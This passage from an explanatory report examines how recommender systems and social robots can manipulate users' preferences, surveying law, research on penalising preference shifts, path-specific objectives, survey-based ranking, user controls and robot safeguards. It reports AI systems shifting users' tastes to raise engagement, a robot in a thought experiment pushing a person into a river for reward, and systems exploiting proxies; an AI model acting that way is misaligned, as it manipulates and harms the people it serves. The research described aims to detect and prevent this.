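| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No, a distorting effect can be enough | Yes, significant and at least reasonably likely | Yes, especially one for children or disabled people |
| DSA, Article 25 | No | No | Only through an online platform it connects to |
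| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | No | No, a systemic risk is enough | Only through a very large platform |
| SB 976 | No | No | Only if it shows minors a personalised feed of users' posts |
| US negligence law | No, carelessness is enough | Yes, actual injury | Yes |

The AI Act applies to AI systems whether or not they have a body. A toy that pleads with a child to keep playing exploits the child's age in the ordinary sense of the word, but a few extra minutes of play would not be significant harm, though months of lost sleep might be. A rehabilitation robot that steers a patient towards easy exercises could delay her recovery, which is a more serious harm. The Act's allowance for medical treatment would help the robot's maker only if the robot followed medical standards and the patient had agreed.

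Another part of Article 5 bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, which could affect robots that learn from people's faces. The early Tega robot, whose reward depended on how positive and engaged a child's face looked, might therefore be illegal in a European school, even if it manipulated nobody. Whether engagement counts as an emotion is debatable, but judging how positive a child looks more clearly involves inferring emotion. The ban would not cover a guide robot that watches museum visitors, unless the museum also used it to assess its staff.

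EU consumer law fills part of the gap that the DSA leaves. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that distort consumers' decisions about buying. It could apply to a companion robot that acts hurt when its owner tries to cancel a subscription, but it would be harder to use against one that only keeps its owner talking.

In the United States, a robot's maker might have a weaker defence than a social media company. Section 230 protects online services from liability for what other people post, but when a robot pleads with someone to stay, the words usually come from the maker or its language model. An injured owner would still have to show that careless design caused the harm. Proving this could be easier if the company had recorded how people responded to each version of the robot, and harder if it had never studied their responses.

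## Objectives and training methods that limit influence on users

Courts and regulators mostly act after a system has affected people, but engineers can act earlier by changing what the system is rewarded for, how far ahead it plans, or what users can tell it directly. Most of these remedies depend on a new measurement or a model of the user, which can be as poor a guide as clicks were.

### Predicting how a new feed would change people

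A company that wants to avoid changing its users' tastes first has to predict what a new recommender would do to them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose learning this from logs before the recommender goes live. The logs record what each person saw and chose, but not what she preferred. The researchers therefore assume a rule that links preferences to choices:

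probability of choosing an item ∝ its share of the feed × e^(β × match)

Here, "match" is how well the item fits her current preferences, and β sets how consistently she picks good matches. If β is zero, she picks at random.

A neural network learns to predict each of a user's choices from her earlier ones. It first estimates her current preferences, then applies the rule linking preferences to choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the simulation starts with her real history, and the new recommender picks a feed. The network simulates her choice from that feed and theLONGER history is used for the next round. The forecast is the average of many such runs. Existing users' preferences may already have changed, so another version of the method works back to the preferences a user started with and estimates how a different recommender would have affected her from the beginning.

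Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. After training on 7,500 histories of ten choices each, the network estimated preferences almost as well as a method that was given the exact rules for how these users changed. It also worked with a somewhat inaccurate β. But the recommenders that produced the histories had chosen their feeds largely at random. A platform that has optimised for clicks for years would have much less varied logs, and a network trained on them might predict badly for feeds unlike any in those logs.

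### Penalising preference shifts

Someone still has to decide which changes to a user's preferences are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues penalise departures from either of two baselines they consider fairly safe, without trying to define a good change. The first is the user's initial preferences. The second is the preferences the user would have formed under random recommendations, a rough substitute for having no recommender.

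The penalty compares how engaging her chosen items are to her now with how engaging they would be under each baseline. If E is engagement by her current preferences, E₀ by her initial ones and Eᵣ by those formed under random recommendations, the objective is

E − ν₁(E − E₀) − ν₂(E − Eᵣ)

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two penalties. If both are one third, this becomes (E + E₀ + Eᵣ)/3, so all three kinds of engagement count equally. The researchers used equal weights.

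In the simulation, a preference is a direction on a circle, and users start at around 130 degrees. They gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with preferences near 80 degrees, and especially near 270, choose more consistently, which makes them more engaged. Random recommendations let most users drift towards 80 degrees, while reinforcement learning drove them to 270. The myopic recommender had a similar but weaker effect. The table gives average totals per simulated user.

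| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By preferences formed under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement from items that users would, on balance, have slightly disliked at the start. With the penalty, it kept users much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than the plain myopic recommender's score. Platforms report gains of half a percent as successes, so few would accept such a loss voluntarily.

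The experiment shows that a penalty can restrain a system that would otherwise manipulate its users. It does not show how often real systems would manipulate users, because the researchers designed the environment to reward manipulation.

A real platform would also have to calculate the penalty from the learned model, which overestimated the unpenalised system's engagement by initial preferences at 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08. The model still ranked the penalised system higher. Among recommenders trained entirely on the learned model, the penalised version scored 5.61 by users' true initial preferences and the unpenalised one −1.24. These results are encouraging, but a more capable recommender might exploit the penalty as another proxy, by finding feeds for which the model badly underestimates the change in users.

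The weight of the penalty matters too. Take the feed that chose between broad and narrow items, and suppose its engineers add clicks judged by the user's original tastes, multiplied by a weight w. Over ten recommendations, the totals are

always broad = 5.0 + 5.0w

always narrow = 6.9 + 3.0w

With equal weight (w = 1), always recommending broad items scores 10.0 and always recommending narrow items scores 9.9. Below a weight of 0.95, always recommending narrow items scores higher again. A longer horizon can also make the penalty too small to change the result. Over eleven recommendations with equal weight, the narrow strategy wins by 11.1 to 11.0, and the broad strategy stays ahead at every feed length only if the weight is 2 or more. Engineers who set the weight using a short test could therefore release a feed whose penalty is too weak.

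A stronger penalty also blocks changes that people would welcome, such as coming to love opera. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their baselines will flag some harmless changes, and that nobody wants a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed. Random recommendations aren't neutral, because they reflect what people happen to upload. The researchers' ideal baseline is how a person's preferences would develop if they could consider everything available, which no experiment can measure.

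### Removing the incentive

Another approach is to calculate the reward so that a system gains nothing by changing its user. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of a system's environment "delicate" if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. A user's preferences are an example. As in Evans and Kasirzadeh's diagram, the system has an incentive to control these preferences because a causal path runs through them to the reward.

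A path-specific objective excludes reward that comes from changing the user's preferences. To calculate it, engineers work out how much reward each action would produce if the user's preferences developed as they would under some default. The default can be a policy the engineers trust, a rule for how preferences normally drift, or the user's current preferences.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate path-specific objectives with an agent, which we can imagine as a robot, trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. A shortcut would earn 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximising robot pushes the person into the river and takes the shortcut. A robot with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the shortcut whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the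 person falls in by accident, the robot will take the shortcut, but the objective gives it no reason to help the person out of the river.

In the example of the broad and narrow items, the objective could treat the user's tastes as fixed at their current level in every calculation. The feed would then gain nothing by making narrow items more attractive to her, so it would show broad ones. But suppose a friend interests her in the narrow subject and her chance of clicking on it rises to 0.6. The feed now shows her narrow items, because 0.6 is more than the 0.5 for broad ones. After three of them her chance of clicking is 0.9, so the feed has changed her tastes even though it had no incentive to do so.

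Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, in which a selection process copied the most successful recommenders. They changed the selection score to count clicks as if readers' interests had followed the default. All three kinds of default slowed the drift in readers' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. (Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it later.)

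The drift continued because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, and an accurate recommender kept showing them the same subjects. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if a person's preferences are "stable", meaning that a system's ordinary behaviour is unlikely to change them for the worse. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically despite influences from many directions. They also describe a case where this fails because the content that most interests a person happens to radicalise her.

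Path-specific objectives are also hard to use outside a simulation, because nobody can observe a user who saw one set of recommendations while her tastes developed as if she had seen another. Experiments alone can't identify the effect that the objective requires over more than one step, so engineers need a model of the user or further assumptions. This dependence is also the main weakness of the preference penalty.

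Engineers can shorten a recommender's planning horizon without such a model, by changing one number. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the unpenalised short-horizon recommender changed users less than the one that planned ahead, but it still changed them substantially. A company can also bring back the long-term incentive by keeping whichever version performs best in a long test.

### Rewarding survey answers

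Platforms have gone further in changing their proxies. Facebook now asks some viewers of Reels, its short-video feed, how well a video matches their interests, and uses a model of the answers in its ranking. Meta reports that in a test on more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. When the model predicts that a video matches someone's interests, surveyed viewers agree 63.2% of the time, up from 48.3% with the older rules. The ranking probably serves people's current interests better, but more than a third of the model's predicted matches are still wrong.

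The choice of question can turn a survey into another measure of engagement. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared how well three survey questions helped predict whether people would return to a large social media platform the next day. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 responses. The first asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time, the second whether it matched their interests, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers to the third question raised the accuracy of the predictions from 78% to 83%, while answers to the other two made no significant difference.

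Bakhshi and colleagues predicted how users would answer a question about how likely they were to return, and used the predictions to promote some videos and demote others. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and reports of bad content fell by 1.36%, so the feed seems to have improved slightly. However, someone with a habit she would like to break could truthfully answer that she is very likely to return. Whether a video was worth her time is closer to what she cares about on reflection, but the researchers didn't use that question because the answers didn't predict whether users would return. They acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-term value to users.

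Surveys about single items also miss preference shifts. The user in the earlier example might sincerely give her tenth narrow item five stars. To learn whether she approves of the change in her preferences, a platform would have to ask about her experience over months. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes an experiment, run with Meta employees, in which Facebook's ranking responds to volunteers' feedback over several months. Even with feedback over that period, a platform would need a comparison group, because a user whose preferences have shifted may approve of the shift.

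Ranking by what people say they want could produce very different feeds from ranking by engagement. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, the feeds that young adults put together differed more from an engagement-maximising feed than random feeds did. The young adults' feeds gave more weight to trustworthiness than the engagement-maximising feed, and contained about as much news from the other political side. But the participants were choosing for imagined people rather than themselves.

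A recommender can gain engagement by leaving people dissatisfied. In a simulation by Carvalho, people on a network either cooperate or cheat, and they look for new contacts when a current one cheats. Recommending cheats produced the most requests for new contacts, and recommending cooperators the fewest. The simulated society was generally better off with competing recommenders than with engagement-maximising ones. Real competition might not help as much, since companies also compete for people's time.

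### Ranking to reduce hostility

Designers can also choose a ranking for its effect on society. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension rearranged, removed or added posts on participants' desktop computers. One ranking promoted posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and a second also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of each party, and a fourth replaced them with ones that a language model predicted both sides would find valuable. The fifth added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

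The five rankings reduced dislike of the other party by an average of about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. The earlier three-month experiment with like-minded content on Facebook could not have detected an effect this small. In their summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team acknowledge that the change is small and add that questions placed in people's feeds during the study showed no effects.

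The effect on engagement was also small and varied by platform. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that such rankings needn't conflict with a platform's business. But users reported slightly worse experiences, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. The researchers expect a larger reduction in hostility if platforms adopt these rankings, partly because people would have a reason to write more constructive posts. Facebook's experience with "meaningful social interactions" suggests that some would instead learn to write whatever the classifier scores highly.

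These rankings also don't reduce influence as such. Four of the five were designed to make people less hostile to their opponents. Participants didn't know which ranking they had, but they had agreed to take part in a study. A platform that introduced such a ranking without telling its users would be covertly changing their attitudes. Many people would approve of the aim, which makes it easy to overlook that the company would be choosing which attitudes to encourage.

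### Letting users correct the feed

Controls give users more say in what a recommender shows them. In June 2026 Instagram extended a feature called Your Algorithm to its main feed, Reels and Explore, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*. The feature shows people a summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them ask for more or less of each.

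*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind such controls at Meta. A language model turns a person's recent activity into a list of interests, such as painting or reality TV, and the system checks each one against what the person watched. When 393 users reviewed their lists, they rated about 88.5% of the interests as accurate. If someone adds or removes an interest, the system stores that edit separately and gives it priority over anything it later infers, until the person changes it.

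A control is useful only if it changes the ranking. Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of the system with parts removed one after another. Removing the extra ranking points for newly added interests cut same-day delivery of matching videos by 8.7 percentage points. Removing the places reserved for these videos near the top of the feed cut it by 11.1 points, and removing the dedicated search for them cut it by 13.7. This is good evidence that adding an interest changes what people see.

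The list shows only part of what the recommender has learned, though, and editing it changes the topics but not the goal of the ranking. A user who adds painting to the list may get whichever painting videos are hardest to stop watching, and her responses then go into the recommender's ordinary training data. Even an accurate list doesn't show which interests she already had and which the feed created.

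Older controls give less weight to what people ask for. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok with automated accounts that showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Some copies of each account, with the same viewing history, then skipped videos on the topic, while others marked them "Not Interested". Both methods reduced the number of such videos, and the "Not Interested" button usually worked better. But users can reach the button only through the share menu or by holding a finger on the video, so many may not know it exists.

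Some accounts then started watching the topic again, and in many cases it soon dominated their feeds. This relapse was less common for sports betting than for cooking or fitness. Because the accounts were automated, Kaplan and colleagues can't tell what a real user would want at that point. She might have changed her mind, but if she had only given in to an impulse, the feed would be putting that impulse ahead of her earlier, more considered request. In principle, Meta's system avoids this for interests that users have removed, because watching more videos doesn't cancel the removal.

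Companies could also misjudge controls by measuring how often people use them rather than whether they improve the feed. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a live system that lets people say in conversation what they want from their feed. The system reduced explicit complaints about content compared with the platform's usual feedback options. Adding buttons with ready-made suggestions raised clicks on the control by 3.3%, but the buttons did not significantly improve the feed by themselves.

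People seem to like controls that work. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for logging films, tried a recommender that accepted requests in plain language. They were more satisfied with its recommendations and found it easier to control, without reporting significantly more effort. But they were taking part in a study about films they cared about. Few users build custom feeds when platforms let them, so controls may do little for the many people who never use them.

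### Safeguards for robots

Researchers can sometimes measure a robot's benefit directly by taking the robot away. Suppose a patient exercises five times a week with one coaching robot, but only once a week without it. With another robot, she exercises four times a week, and three times when it is gone. The first robot gets more compliance, but the second has done more to help her exercise independently. Such tests could also identify a robot that has made its patient less willing to try hard exercises by repeatedly choosing easy ones.

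Autonomy is harder to measure. Researchers could count how often a patient starts exercising without a prompt, or how often she overrules the robot. But if these counts were part of the reward, a robot could make bad suggestions so that she would overrule it more often. The counts are safer as checks that engineers keep out of training, alongside questions about whether the patient still has the goals she started with.

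Letting people set the robot's behaviour gives them more control, but it takes effort. Andriella and colleagues point out that settings disadvantage people who lack the time, confidence or technical skill to use them, which may include many of the people who need care robots. As a compromise, the robot can propose a change and ask the person to approve it. This could protect the person's autonomy and make them less likely to rely on the robot too much. But it also slows the robot down, people may give contradictory answers, and it is unclear whether they would keep answering carefully for months. Designers may also have to accept less engagement, since the museum guide robot Lindsey gave longer tours when it stopped asking visitors whether they wanted to hear more.

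Some robots should also be designed with a plan for ending their use. Andriella and colleagues include the end of a robot's life as one of six phases of personalisation, along with design, data collection, modelling, interaction and evaluation. For a rehabilitation robot, planning for this phase could mean agreeing on an end date, reducing its prompts week by week and deciding what happens to the patient's stored profile. A companion robot for someone with dementia might need a slower handover to human carers, because losing it could cause grief. A robot rewarded for engagement would lose reward under such a plan, and a company that charges a subscription would lose money.

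Researchers have tested only a few of these safeguards. The trial of Tega, the storytelling robot, measured children's vocabulary separately from their engagement. The physiotherapy robot's safeguard against asking too much has been tested in simulation, but not in a trial with patients. Asking people to approve each change and planning for the robot's withdrawal remain proposals, and no trial seems to have compared robots with and without them. Such a trial would have to keep following people after the robot had gone.
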